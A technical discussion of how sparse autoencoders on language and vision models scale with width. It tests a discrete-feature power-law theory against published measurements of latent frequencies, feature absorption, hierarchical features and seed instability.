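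The same reasoning implies that an autoencoder of width N needs tokens in proportion to N^(1 + α) to fill all its latents. For α = 0.18, an eightfold increase in width would take almost 12 times the tokens. The GPT-4 autoencoders needed only about four times as many, since their training length grew as N^0.65. The theory could still be right about width if features occurred often enough that the number of occurrences was never the limit. With α = 0.18 and an average of 50 features per token, the 16-millionth most common feature would appear about 1,000 times in the 40 billion tokens that the largest GPT-4 autoencoder was trained on.

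Learning time also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a toy model on two skills of unequal frequency. The time to learn the rarer skill grew roughly as 1/p with plain gradient descent, and more slowly with the widely used optimizer Adam. In a small network trained with Adam on two tasks, one a tenth as frequent as the other, the rarer task took only about twice as long to learn. It is therefore doubtful that learning with Adam takes a fixed number of occurrences, which makes a growth of N^0.65 less surprising.

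### The order of discovery in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues tested whether autoencoders find common concepts first. They used three autoencoders trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, of which roughly 1.0, 2.7 and 12 million were live. The concepts were chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 in each category. Each had a single unambiguous name, and the researchers counted how often that name occurred in text similar to the autoencoders' training data.

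To decide whether an autoencoder had a latent for a concept, they gave Claude a phrase ending in the concept's name, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five most active latents on the last token. Claude wrote an explanation of what each latent responds to, and a human rater judged whether the explanation specifically identified the concept. An explanation that mentioned mid-20th-century physicists such as Feynman would not count, but one that added "especially Richard Feynman" would barely count.

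Common concepts almost always had a latent, and rare ones usually did not. In each autoencoder, a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live latents. Multiplying the frequencies by the number of live latents made the three curves roughly coincide. On this evidence, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need an autoencoder with about a billion live latents.

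The theory also predicts a threshold. The rarest feature with a latent has frequency p_N, which falls as N^(−(1 + α)). The largest autoencoder has 11.4 times as many live latents as the smallest, so its threshold should be lower by a factor of 11.4 if α = 0 and 17.7 if α = 0.18. After rescaling, the curves for α = 0.18 would be offset by a factor of only 1.6 on an axis that covers several orders of magnitude, so an approximate overlap does not rule out α = 0.18. At α = 0.5 the offset would be 3.4, which should be easier to see. The result therefore favours a small α. Templeton and colleagues speculate about a connection with Zipf's law.

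The results only partly match the theory, which predicts a sharp threshold, whereas the measured curves were S-shaped. Some of this difference probably comes from measurement error. For instance, counts of the word "lead" include the verb as well as the metal. The experiment also covers only concepts with one-word names, and a latent's frequency may differ from that of a word.

Other observations from the same autoencoders conflict with D = N and with the way the theory counts error. The smallest had one latent for San Francisco and the largest had eleven, so some of the extra width went to splitting up what a narrower autoencoder had already found. An autoencoder can also partly reconstruct a concept that has no latent of its own. As Templeton and colleagues point out, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Missing such a feature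 would add less than p_i × m_i² to the error.

### Features too rare to find

Even the largest autoencoder had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, though Claude could list all of them. In a July 2024 note from Anthropic, Chris Olah argued that the gap is probably much larger than this suggests. The autoencoder had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude also knew about small coffee shops and could answer questions about street intersections. If each neighbourhood has a hundred or more such places, there should be at least a hundred times as many features as the 13 million the autoencoder had found. Olah called the missing features a kind of dark matter, and suggested that without a much more efficient method it may be effectively impossible to find features rarer than some level.

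The argument concerns how many features are missing, not how much error they cause. Olah notes that the missing features are less important because they are uncommon. Suppose there are a billion features and an autoencoder has found the 10 million most common, so it has missed 99%. Under the theory, if all features have equal magnitudes, the missing ones account for about 3% of the variance when α = 0.18 and about 22% when α = 0. An autoencoder with a reconstruction error of a few percent could therefore be missing nearly all of the features.

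The estimate of a hundred per neighbourhood is an intuition about what Claude knows. It assumes that each known fact has its own feature, but a model could instead represent a coffee shop by combining features for its street, its type of business and its name. It would then have far fewer features than things it knows.

### The exponents GPT-4 requires

If w = α, the GPT-4 fit requires α = 0.16 at k = 32, 0.18 at k = 50 and 0.22 at k = 128. Each value is plausible on its own and gives a distribution close to Zipf's law, as the Claude 3 Sonnet result would suggest. But the values are inconsistent with each other, because the same features in the same text would need different relative frequencies at different k. The feature at rank 1,000 would have to be about 3,100 times as common as the feature at rank 1,000,000 when k = 32, and 4,600 times as common when k = 128.

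The theory also determines the height of the curve once α is known. At a width of 131,072 and α = 0.18, it predicts an error of 0.11, while the reducible part of the GPT-4 fit at k = 50 is about 0.20. This mismatch is less serious because the height depends on the most common features. If their frequencies fell more slowly with rank than in the power law, more of the total would lie in the tail and the predicted error would rise, but the slope at large N would stay the same.

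The derivation does not include k because it assumes that the autoencoder reconstructs every feature that has a latent whenever that feature is present. TopK allows this only if no more than k such features are present at once. This limit can be added without changing anything else. Suppose all features have equal magnitude, α = 0.18, and features occur independently, with an average of 50 present on each input. If an input has more than k features with latents, the autoencoder reconstructs k of them and the rest add to the error.

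Between widths of 16,384 and 131,072, the slope of the error is then 0.18 at k = 128, about 0.14 at k = 50, and almost zero at k = 32. At k = 32, nearly every input already has more than 32 features with latents, so a new latent can only replace another one.

The slope rises with k, as it does in GPT-4, but far too abruptly. The raw slope of the GPT-4 curve rises only from 0.10 to 0.14 between k = 32 and k = 128. Changing the average of 50 moves the jump to a different k but doesn't make it much more gradual. A gradual rise would need features of unequal magnitude, so that a new latent for a strong, rare feature could still reduce the error by displacing a weak, common one.

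## Estimating feature frequencies from how often latents fire

The theory of discrete features predicts that w = α, so measuring α without using the loss curve would test the theory directly. It is easy to count how often each latent fires (is active), and sorting the latents from most to least frequent gives a curve of frequency against rank. If every latent stands for exactly one feature, the slope of that curve on logarithmic axes is −(1 + α).

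### The Gemma Scope latents

Michaud and colleagues made this measurement on Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. Between the 100th and the 10,000th most frequent latent, the slope was −0.74 for an autoencoder with about 16,000 latents and −0.57 for one with about 32,000. In the September 2025 version of their paper, they conclude that if latents matched features one-to-one, α would be about 0.5 to 0.7.

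This doesn't follow from the paper's definition of α, which makes frequencies proportional to i^(−(1 + α)). The paper's simulation with α = 0.5 uses i^(−1.5), consistent with that definition. A slope of −0.74 then means 1 + α = 0.74, so α = −0.26, and a slope of −0.57 means α = −0.43. Dropping the minus sign from the slopes and forgetting to subtract 1 gives the published range. Between ranks 100 and 10,000, frequency would fall by a factor of 1,000 with α = 0.5 and about 2,500 with α = 0.7, but the fitted slopes correspond to factors of only 30 and 14.

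The slip does not affect the paper's derivations, which hold for any positive α, and Michaud and colleagues present the estimate as speculation. But it does change what the measurement implies about the width exponent. An α of 0.5 to 0.7 would predict a curve three to four times as steep as the GPT-4 fit at k = 50, while a negative α predicts no fixed exponent.

The two slopes are also hard to reconcile with each other. In the theory, doubling the width keeps the features already found and adds rarer ones, so two autoencoders trained on the same layer at the same sparsity level should give the same curve between ranks 100 and 10,000. But the ratio of the frequency at rank 10,000 to the frequency at rank 100 is about 2.2 times as large in the wider autoencoder as in the narrower one. This could be because the autoencoders differ in layer or sparsity, or because latents don't match features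 one to one.

Sparsity matters because the latents' frequencies add up to k, the average number of latents active on an input. Raising k from 32 to 128 at a fixed width therefore quadruples the total. The features' frequencies don't change, so at most one value of k can give the right total.

### What a slope shallower than −1 implies

As with strict Zipf frequencies, the tail sum diverges when α is negative. So either the list of features ends at some rank M, or the curve gets steeper beyond the ranks in the fit.

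Suppose first that the list ends at M and the slope holds all the way. Writing a for the size of α (0.26 or 0.43 here), the error from features without a latent is then approximately

error(N) ≈ 1 − (N/M)^a

and its local exponent, the slope of the error curve at width N, is

a / ((M/N)^a − 1)

This is the finite-list formula from the discrete case with a negative α. The table gives both quantities for several values of M. The errors come from the full sums, which differ slightly from the approximation.

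| Slope of the frequency curve | Number of features (M) | Error at N = 16,384 | Error at N = 131,072 | Local exponent at N = 16,384 | Local exponent at N = 131,072 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.74 | 1 million | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| −0.74 | 10 million | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| −0.74 | 1 billion | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| −0.57 | 10 million | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

With 10 million features and a slope of −0.74, an eightfold increase in width lowers the error from 0.82 to 0.68, an average exponent of 0.09. Most of the error comes from rare features because there are so many of them, and 131,072 latents cover little more than 1% of the 10 million. Changing the number of features, M, from 1 million to 1 billion lowers the exponent at a width of 131,072 from 0.37 to 0.03. The prediction therefore depends mainly on M, which is unknown.

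One can always choose the number of features, M, to match a single measured exponent. For example, a slope of −0.74 gives w = 0.18 at a width of 131,072 if M is about 4.1 million. But the local exponent would then rise from 0.08 at 16,384 latents to 0.61 at 1,048,576. The GPT-4 curve bends the other way, and a floor is unlikely to mask a sevenfold change in the exponent.

The curve may instead steepen at higher ranks, as word counts do among very rare words. The error depends on the slope beyond rank N, where the autoencoder has no latents, and α could be positive there. Applying a slope fitted up to rank 10,000 in a 16,000-latent autoencoder to widths of 131,072 or more is therefore an extrapolation. Fitting the high ranks of an autoencoder with millions of latents would reduce this problem, although its rarest latents are likely to be the least well trained.

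### The exponent of the language model's own loss

Michaud and colleagues suggest a second proxy, the rate at which language models improve with size, but call it highly speculative. Two published measurements of how prediction loss falls with the number of parameters give exponents of 0.07 and 0.34. If the features in the activations are the quanta of the quantization model, and each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, α should lie between these two values.

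The exponents in the GPT-4 autoencoder fit, 0.16 to 0.22, lie inside the range of 0.07 to 0.34, but that range is too wide for the agreement to be strong evidence. Halving the part of the loss that shrinks as the autoencoder grows takes about 20,000 times as many parameters at an exponent of 0.07 and about 8 times as many at 0.34.

Equating features with quanta is also doubtful. A quantum may involve many layers, while an autoencoder is trained on the activations of one. Many quanta could use the same feature, and some may not appear in that layer's activations at all. The estimate also depends on loss curves, because it takes the exponent of one loss curve, assumes that frequencies caused it, and uses the result to predict the exponent of another.

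### Frequencies in vision and retrieval models

Researchers in image and text search have also measured latent frequencies, to find out whether a search engine can treat latents as words. BM25, a standard scoring formula for search, gives more weight to rare words than to common ones, and it works well because word frequencies are so unequal. If latent frequencies are similarly unequal, a search engine can score latents the same way.

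Han, Park and Seo (2026), in *Visual Words Meet BM25*, trained an autoencoder with 18,432 latents on SigLIP2, a vision model that represents each image as 729 patches. They applied it to seven image collections, including birds, cars, aircraft and food. The exponents they fitted to the frequency curves ranged from 1.20 to 2.32. If these curves described feature frequencies, α would be between 0.20 and 1.32.

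Their counts measure something quite different from the Gemma Scope curves. They added up each latent's activations over all the patches in an image, kept the 16 latents with the largest totals, and counted the images in which each latent was kept. About 3,100 latents were active in a typical image before this filter, so it removed more than 99% of the occurrences. Depending on the collection, only 527 to 3,240 latents were kept in at least one image. A latent that is often present but rarely among the strongest would fall far down the ranking or disappear from it, which probably makes the curve steeper.

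The same autoencoder gave a different exponent for each collection. This is expected, since bird photographs and food photographs contain different things, but it means α depends on the data as well as the model. Latent frequencies measured on one kind of text therefore can't be combined with a loss curve measured on another.

In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 32,768 latents and k = 16 on the token activations of three text-retrieval models. For one model, they plotted how often the latents occur across MS MARCO, a large collection of web passages. The curve begins with a group of latents that occur almost everywhere, then falls less steeply than the curve for words in the same collection. They did not fit an exponent, but if the words follow Zipf's law closely, α would be below zero, as in Gemma Scope. However, word curves tend to steepen at the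 rare end, so the comparison doesn't determine the sign of α.

Counting by passage could partly explain the flat start. If a passage has 100 tokens and a latent fires on each token independently, a latent that fires on 10% of tokens occurs in practically every passage, one that fires on 1% of tokens occurs in 63% of passages, and one that fires on 0.01% occurs in 1%. A thousandfold difference in token frequency becomes a hundredfold difference in passage frequency, and nearly all of the narrowing is among the common latents. Real latents tend to repeat within a passage, which would weaken the effect.

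| Autoencoder | What counts as an occurrence | Slope | α if each latent is one feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, 16,000 latents | The latent fires on a token | −0.74 | −0.26 |
| Gemma Scope, 32,000 latents | The latent fires on a token | −0.57 | −0.43 |
| SigLIP2 (Han and colleagues) | The latent is among the 16 strongest in an image | −1.20 to −2.32 | 0.20 to 1.32 |

The measured slopes therefore disagree on whether α is even positive, and the definition of an occurrence may account for much of the disagreement.

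### How latent frequencies depart from feature frequencies

Suppose the true α is 0.18, the value that the GPT-4 fit would need at k = 50. Feature frequency would then fall by a factor of about 230 between ranks 100 and 10,000. Latent frequency falls by a factor of 30 in the narrower Gemma Scope autoencoder, so the latent at rank 10,000 would have to fire about 7.6 times too often relative to the one at rank 100, and about 17 times too often in the wider autoencoder.

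Splitting, in which several latents divide up one feature, is an obvious candidate, but it does not necessarily change the slope. If every feature splits into ten latents that each cover a tenth of its occurrences, all frequencies are divided by ten and all ranks are multiplied by ten. The curve shifts right and down, and its slope stays at −1.18.

Tiling a feature manifold, which can assign many latents to one common feature, has a larger effect. If the most common feature takes 1,000 latents of equal frequency and every other feature takes one, the slope between ranks 100 and 10,000 changes only from −1.18 to −1.15. With 5,000 latents on that feature, a third of a 15,000-latent autoencoder, the slope becomes −1.00, which is still steeper than −0.74. Tiling many common features at once could produce −0.74.

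Absorption works in the right direction, because it makes latents for general features fire less often. If the latent at rank 100 misses half of its feature's occurrences and the latent at rank 10,000 misses none, the slope becomes −1.03. Michaud and colleagues also describe latents for combinations of features as a distortion. These latents add entries to the list that don't correspond to any single feature.

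Latents can also fire when their feature is absent. For a latent that stands for one feature, let precision be the share of its activations on which the feature is really present, and recall the share of the feature's occurrences on which it fires. Both describe the same set of correct activations, so

latent frequency = feature frequency × recall / precision

A latent with a recall of 0.98 and a precision of 0.80 fires 1.2 times as often as its feature occurs. If every latent had these values, the whole curve would move up without changing its slope. For the slope to change, precision has to get worse as features get rarer. A 7.6-fold distortion would need a precision of about 0.13 at rank 10,000 if all the other values were perfect.

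Precision may well be lower for rare features. When an autoencoder has fewer latents than features, training favors latents that respond to a mixture of several features. *SynthSAEBench*, the benchmark with artificial features, attributes part of the poor quality of its autoencoders to this mixing. A latent that mainly represents a rare feature but also responds weakly to a few common ones could easily fire many times more often than the rare feature occurs.

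Dead latents distort the curve less directly. They go to the bottom of the sorted list, so the live latents keep their ranks. If training fails on features at random, the remaining features move up the ranking by a constant factor and the slope doesn't change. If it fails mostly on rare features, the curve drops away early. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on artificial data with 1,024 features in 256 dimensions. When the feature directions were independent, few latents died. When the directions shared a strong common component, TopK autoencoders lost more than 95% of their latents. None of the autoencoders used the extra loss term that Gao and colleagues added to revive dead latents, so these death rates are close to a worst case.

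Even with such a term, *SynthSAEBench* gives examples of latents that have almost died. They still fire occasionally, but at a rate far below the threshold for counting a latent as dead. In a frequency plot, they would look exactly like latents for very rare features.

### Recovery of features with known frequencies

Experimenters can check these distortions on artificial data, where they choose the feature frequencies. The default setting of *SynthSAEBench* has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Their nominal Zipf exponent is 0.5 (α = −0.5 in the notation used here), but the benchmark rescales the probabilities to run from 0.4 down to 0.0005. The average slope over the whole list is therefore −0.69, between the two Gemma Scope slopes.

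Chanin and Garriga-Alonso scored each of the autoencoders' 4,096 latents on how well its activations predict the presence of the best-matching feature. They used F1, an average of precision and recall that is low if either is low. The best design averaged about 0.88, while simple classifiers trained with the correct answers reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The autoencoders' inputs therefore contain enough information to detect these features almost perfectly, but the autoencoders don't extract all of it. An average F1 of 0.88 is consistent with the 1.2-fold distortion above, though the rarest latents could score much lower.

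Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, made feature frequency proportional to rank to the power −s, with s equal to 0, 0.5, 0.7 or 1, so α = s − 1 ranges from −1 (all features equally common) to 0 (Zipf's law). The data had 768 dimensions and between 3,072 and 12,288 features, and an average input contained 60 of them. There were enough latents for every feature to have its own. The recovery score is the average cosine similarity between each latent's direction and that of its matched feature, so 1 is perfect.

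| s | α | TopK, 3,072 features | TopK, 12,288 features | ReLU, 3,072 features | ReLU, 12,288 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

With 3,072 features, recovery gets worse as the frequencies become more unequal, especially for the ReLU autoencoders. With 12,288 features, recovery is poor in every case, and the TopK score rises with s, probably because the common features become more frequent and so easier to learn. A score of 0.18 is close to chance, since random directions in this many dimensions typically have a nearest neighbour with a similarity of about 0.15. Because the scores are averages over all features, 0.36 could mean that about a quarter of the features were recovered well and the others hardly at all.

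The theory of discrete features predicts full recovery in all of these cases, because there are enough latents for all the features. A shortage of examples can't explain the failure either, since even in the hardest setting the rarest feature occurs about 490 times in the million training inputs. Choi and colleagues also tested a method that replaces the encoder with a search for the best sparse combination of directions on each input, and it recovered the features almost perfectly in all 16 settings. The failure therefore comes from how ordinary autoencoders learn, so a rare feature without a latent is weak evidence that the autoencoder was too narrow.

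An autoencoder can learn good feature directions even if its latents fire at the wrong frequencies. At s = 0.5 with 3,072 features, the ReLU autoencoder had a recovery score of 0.97, but an average input contained 60 features and activated 113 latents. When Choi and colleagues kept the directions and recomputed the activations with the search, the number of active latents fell to 70.

One could calibrate the Gemma Scope measurement by training autoencoders on artificial data with a known α, fitting the slope of their latent frequencies over the same relative range of ranks, and measuring how far it lies from −(1 + α). If an α near 0.18 regularly produced slopes around −0.7, the Gemma Scope curves would be compatible with the GPT-4 exponent. Otherwise, feature frequencies alone would be a poor explanation of the exponent.

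## Features arranged in hierarchies

The discrete-feature derivation assumes that feature frequencies follow a power law and that features are unrelated. But many features are nested. For example, every text about a dog is also about an animal. Nesting can produce a power law by itself. It also creates an incentive for an autoencoder to learn latents that match no single feature, which undermines the rule of one latent per feature.

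### Splitting and absorption

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) defines a parent feature as one that is present whenever its child feature is. For example, "animal" is a parent of "dog". In splitting, a wider autoencoder replaces a parent's latent, such as "maths", with latents for its children, such as "algebra" and "geometry". In absorption, the parent's latent remains but stops firing on inputs where a child's latent fires.

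A sparsity penalty rewards absorption because it lets one latent fire in place of two. Suppose "animal" and "dog" have perpendicular directions and value 1 when present. With one latent for each, reconstructing a dog text takes two activations of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. If the dog latent instead points along the sum of the two directions, it reconstructs the same text alone with an activation of √2, for a penalty of 1.41λ. The animal latent then stays at zero on dogs but still fires on cats and horses. The reconstruction is equally good with the same number of latents, but the penalty on dog texts is 29% lower. Under TopK, absorption frees one of the k active latents on those texts.

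Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features and four latents. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside a more common one, the common feature's latent stopped firing on those inputs, and the rarer feature's latent pointed along the sum of the two feature directions.

The same thing happens in language models. One latent in a Gemma Scope autoencoder fires on most tokens that begin with S, but not on "short". A latent for variants of "short" fires instead. Its alignment with the "starts with S" direction is about a fifth of the main latent's, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes about as much of that direction. When the team removed that component, the "short" latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. They found absorption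 in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the width or sparsity did not eliminate it.

### A tree that produces a power law

Suppose every feature has b children, of which at most one is present at a time, and that some child is present on a share q of the parent's occurrences. Each child then has q/b times its parent's frequency. If the feature at the top of the tree has frequency p, level ℓ contains

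b^ℓ features, each with frequency p × (q/b)^ℓ

Each level is b times as large as the one above, so the features at level ℓ have ranks of roughly b^ℓ, which means that ℓ is about ln i / ln b. Substituting this into the frequency gives

p_i ∝ i^(−(1 + α)), with α = ln(1/q) / ln b

For b = 10 and q = 0.66, α = 0.416 / 2.303 = 0.18, which is the exponent that the GPT-4 fit requires at k = 50. With these values, roughly two thirds of animal texts would concern one of ten kinds of animal, two thirds of dog texts would concern one of ten breeds, and so on down the hierarchy.

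This calculation is an illustration, and a non-exhaustive literature search found no published derivation of the formula. The closest match is *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery* (2026), which analyses a hierarchical model in which many abrupt learning steps add up to a smooth learning curve. The power law in that model is an assumption about the signal and does not come from branching.

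An autoencoder with a latent for every feature down to level 4 needs 11,111 latents, and its normalised error is q^5, or 0.125. Including level 5 raises the total to 111,111 latents and lowers the error to 0.083. Between these points, the curve's slope rises from 0.04 to 0.57, averaging 0.18, because all the features within a level are equally common. Trees with uneven branches would have smoother curves.

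A real model would presumably have many trees. With 100 trees, 111,100 latents reach only level 3 and the error is 0.19, close to the reducible error of about 0.20 in the GPT-4 fit at a similar width. This match is weak evidence because the number of trees is an additional free parameter, which changes the height of the curve but not its slope.

The exponent is sensitive to both b and q:

| Children per feature (b) | α if q = 0.5 | α if q = 0.66 | α if q = 0.9 | q needed for α = 0.18 |
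|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.44 |

When q = 1, every occurrence of a parent includes a child, and the frequencies follow Zipf's law exactly. If several children can be present at once, q is the average number present and can exceed 1, which makes α negative. The Gemma Scope slope of −0.74 would require q = 1.8 at b = 10.

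Like the discrete model, the tree doesn't explain why w changes with k. To match the GPT-4 exponents at b = 10, q would have to fall from 0.69 at k = 32 to 0.60 at k = 128.

Absorption leaves the tree's exponent unchanged. If each latent represents a feature together with all its ancestors, only the deepest available latent has to fire, and the error still comes from the levels below it. This assumes that the features on a path have fixed relative strengths. With q = 0.66, a path contains 2.9 features on average, so an input with 50 features would need only about 17 active latents. In the discrete model, extra width gave almost no benefit at k = 32, and absorption would remove that limitation.

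The tree can also be used to estimate how much absorption distorts measured frequencies. If absorption is complete, a latent fires on only 34% of its feature's occurrences, unless the feature's children have no latents. In a 16,000-latent autoencoder, this exception applies to nearly all latents around rank 10,000 but not to those around rank 100. Absorption therefore changes the slope between the two ranks from −1.18 to −0.95, about half of the way to the −0.74 in Gemma Scope.

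*Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses "hierarchical" more loosely, to mean that a few latents account for most of the variance. In three TopK autoencoders of different sizes, the mean squared activation of the latents fell with rank as a power law with an exponent between −1.03 and −1.27. This quantity combines how often a latent fires with how strongly, so if each latent were one feature, the importance exponent γ would be 0.03 to 0.27, a range that includes the GPT-4 values. The fits cover only the middle ranks and are not close (R² of 0.74 to 0.86), and the mean squared activation of the rarest latents falls off faster than the power law. The measurements support the version of the theory with w = γ, but they are not evidence of a tree.

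### The recovery principle

Peng and colleagues ask when an autoencoder that is too narrow for all the features will still find the most common ones. They assume that each activation vector is a sum of at most K feature directions, and that no small set of these directions comes close to cancelling out. Their recovery principle then requires four conditions:

- Exactly K features are present on each input, and the autoencoder uses k = K.
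- The autoencoder's error is within a constant factor of the best possible at its width.
- For any two features, each occurs without the other at least some fixed share of the time.
- The strengths of the features present vary over a full range and are not tied to one another.

Under these conditions, the autoencoder recovers feature i whenever

p_i ≥ C × (sum of p_j over all j > N)

where C is a constant that does not depend on N. With power-law frequencies the right-hand side falls as N^(−α), so the guarantee covers about N^(α/(1 + α)) features. This is a weak guarantee for small α. At α = 0.18 and a width of 131,072, it covers about 6 features if one ignores the constant, and at α = 0.5 about 50. Peng and colleagues suspect that the bound is loose, and their simulations with up to 4,096 features recovered far more than it promises.

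The proof also shows that the error is at most a constant times the same tail sum. Under the four conditions, w is therefore at least α, which supports the discrete-feature derivation. But the experiments measure how well latents match each other and detect known categories. They do not plot error against width, so there is no measured exponent to compare with the theory. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* reports exponents for text embeddings, but these come from a different model.

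Nested features violate the third condition because a child never occurs without its parent. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a separate version for families of one parent and two children, where exactly one child is present whenever the parent is. A wide enough autoencoder has latents that fire in the same patterns as all three features, provided that the parent's frequency exceeds a constant times the total frequency of the families beyond rank N/3.

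The theorem does not determine the directions of these latents. If "animal" has strength s and "dog" has strength t, then for any number c,

s × animal + t × dog = (s + ct) × animal + t × (dog − c × animal)

so different directions can give the same reconstruction. Absorption corresponds to a negative c. At s = t = 1 and c = −1, the animal latent drops to zero on dogs and the dog latent points along the sum. The theorem rules this out by letting the child be stronger than the parent on some inputs, where s + ct would be negative. In the four-feature experiment by Chanin and colleagues both strengths were always 1, so absorption cost nothing. Whether an autoencoder keeps its parents may therefore depend on how independently parents and children vary in strength inside a language model.

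### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on about 90 million embeddings from each of two models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. The widths ran from 512 to 131,072, and k rose with width from 32 to 128. They counted two latents as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7.

About 70% of the latents at width 4,096 persisted in every wider autoencoder. Persistent latents tended to be more frequent than the others, as the theory requires. At widths from 16,384 to 65,536, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more frequent than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80% to 92% of the time. The link was weaker at the smallest widths. These results directly support the assumption that autoencoders find features roughly in order of frequency.

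Autoencoders trained on different text should share the features that occur often in both collections. Across five training sets, between 26% and 59% of the latents at width 16,384 had a match in another autoencoder. At most 15% of principal components, the directions of greatest variance in each collection, had a match, and typically about 1% did. The matching latents were again mostly those that were frequent in both collections.

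The team tested the hierarchical version on labelled categories at several levels of three hierarchies: first letters and two-letter prefixes of words, continents and countries of cities, and the taxonomy of living species. For each category, they looked for the single latent that detected it best. Detection was best at the two largest widths for every level of all three hierarchies. For some parent categories, detection got worse as width increased before it got better. The table shows how often the best latents for "starts with a" in the Gemini autoencoders fired on words with three different prefixes.

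| Width | k | Words starting "ab" | Words starting "ap" | Words starting "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

Peng and colleagues explain the dip with a parent feature, "pet", and its children, "cat" and "dog". With one latent for the family, the best direction is mostly "pet" with a little of each child. With two, the best directions are "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", so no latent fires on all pets. With three, each feature can have its own latent.

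The discrete theory gives each feature one latent, which is not the best allocation for nested features. Suppose in this example that half of pets are cats, half are dogs, and every value is 1. Giving latents to features in order of frequency leaves an error of 1 with one latent, 0.5 with two and 0 with three. The combined directions leave 0.5, 0 and 0, so their third latent, which restores the parent feature, does not reduce the error. It would help only if some pets were neither cats nor dogs, or if the strengths varied.

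The parents may return more because of k than because of width. The two widest autoencoders are the only ones in the main series with k = 128, and the dip disappeared when the team also trained the narrower ones with k = 128. If k is too small for the number of features present, latents that combine a parent with a child are more useful.

Parent and child latents can coexist in one autoencoder. In the widest Gemini autoencoder, the team found 114,762 parent-child pairs, including a chain from music to jazz to John Coltrane. The text-embedding autoencoders in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* also contain "feature families", each with one frequent parent and several rarer children. Measuring b and q on a graph of these parent-child links would give a value of α that does not depend on any loss curve.

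### Instability across seeds

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, varying only the random seed for the starting weights, and found that only 30% of the latents were shared across seeds. If autoencoders found a fixed list of features in order of frequency, nearly all of the latents should be shared. TopK autoencoders were more sensitive to the seed than ReLU autoencoders with a sparsity penalty, even at equal sparsity.

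Peng and colleagues ran the same check on the Gemini embeddings at three widths.

| Width | Matched under another seed | Matched in every wider autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 92% | 59% |
| 4,096 | 87% | 73% |
| 32,768 | 54% | 48% |

At width 32,768, changing the seed loses almost as many latents as changing the width, so comparing sizes cannot easily separate splitting from chance. At width 512, the seed has little effect, so most of the losses must come from the change in width or k.

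In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied which latents fail to reappear in other training runs. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and k = 64. A latent reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average, but most reappeared in almost every run and a smaller group in almost none. The stable latents fired on 0.44% of tokens on average and the unstable ones on 0.18%. Switching off unstable latents barely changed the reconstruction, even when the team switched off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to compensate for their lower frequency.

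The frequency account can tolerate a good deal of this. With α = 0.18, suppose an autoencoder misses the rarest 30% of the features it should have found and instead finds the same number of features immediately below them in frequency. Its error rises by only 2%, because neighbouring features in the tail have similar frequencies. Two autoencoders could therefore lie on the same error curve with quite different rare latents. The derivation of w would still hold in such cases, but it would be wrong to claim that an autoencoder of width N has found the N most common features.

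Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents of different runs point in different directions but span much the same lower-dimensional part of the activation space. Each run seems to divide the same region along different axes, so the differences between seeds are not fully explained by each run sampling different rare features. They reproduced the effect with artificial features confined to a few dimensions, where autoencoders recovered the region but not the individual features. For such regions, the assumption that each feature is one direction that one latent can represent looks doubtful, and it is unclear how to count the regions in D.

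### What an optimal dictionary extracts

Some of these patterns would appear even with perfect training. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derives conditions that the latents must satisfy at any optimum of the squared error plus a penalty on activations. He assumes an ideal encoder, which can choose the best activations for every input.

Two latents can coexist at any angle if they meet the main condition, that each covers its full range of values while the other is off. A parent latent such as "dog" and its child "labrador" break this condition, because "labrador" is always off when "dog" is off. Unless the two directions are identical, some small change always lowers the loss, so a nested pair can never be part of an optimal solution. Splitting and absorption both restore stability by making the latents mutually exclusive. After absorption, the "dog" latent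 fires only for dogs whose breed has no latent of its own.

If the dictionary has a latent for "dog" but none for "labrador", the optimal "dog" direction includes some of the labrador direction. The same blending occurs in the one-latent solution for pets, and it is another reason why a missing feature adds less than its full p_i × m_i² to the error. In the regular tree, blending lowers the error by the same proportion at every level, so it would change the height of the curve but not w.

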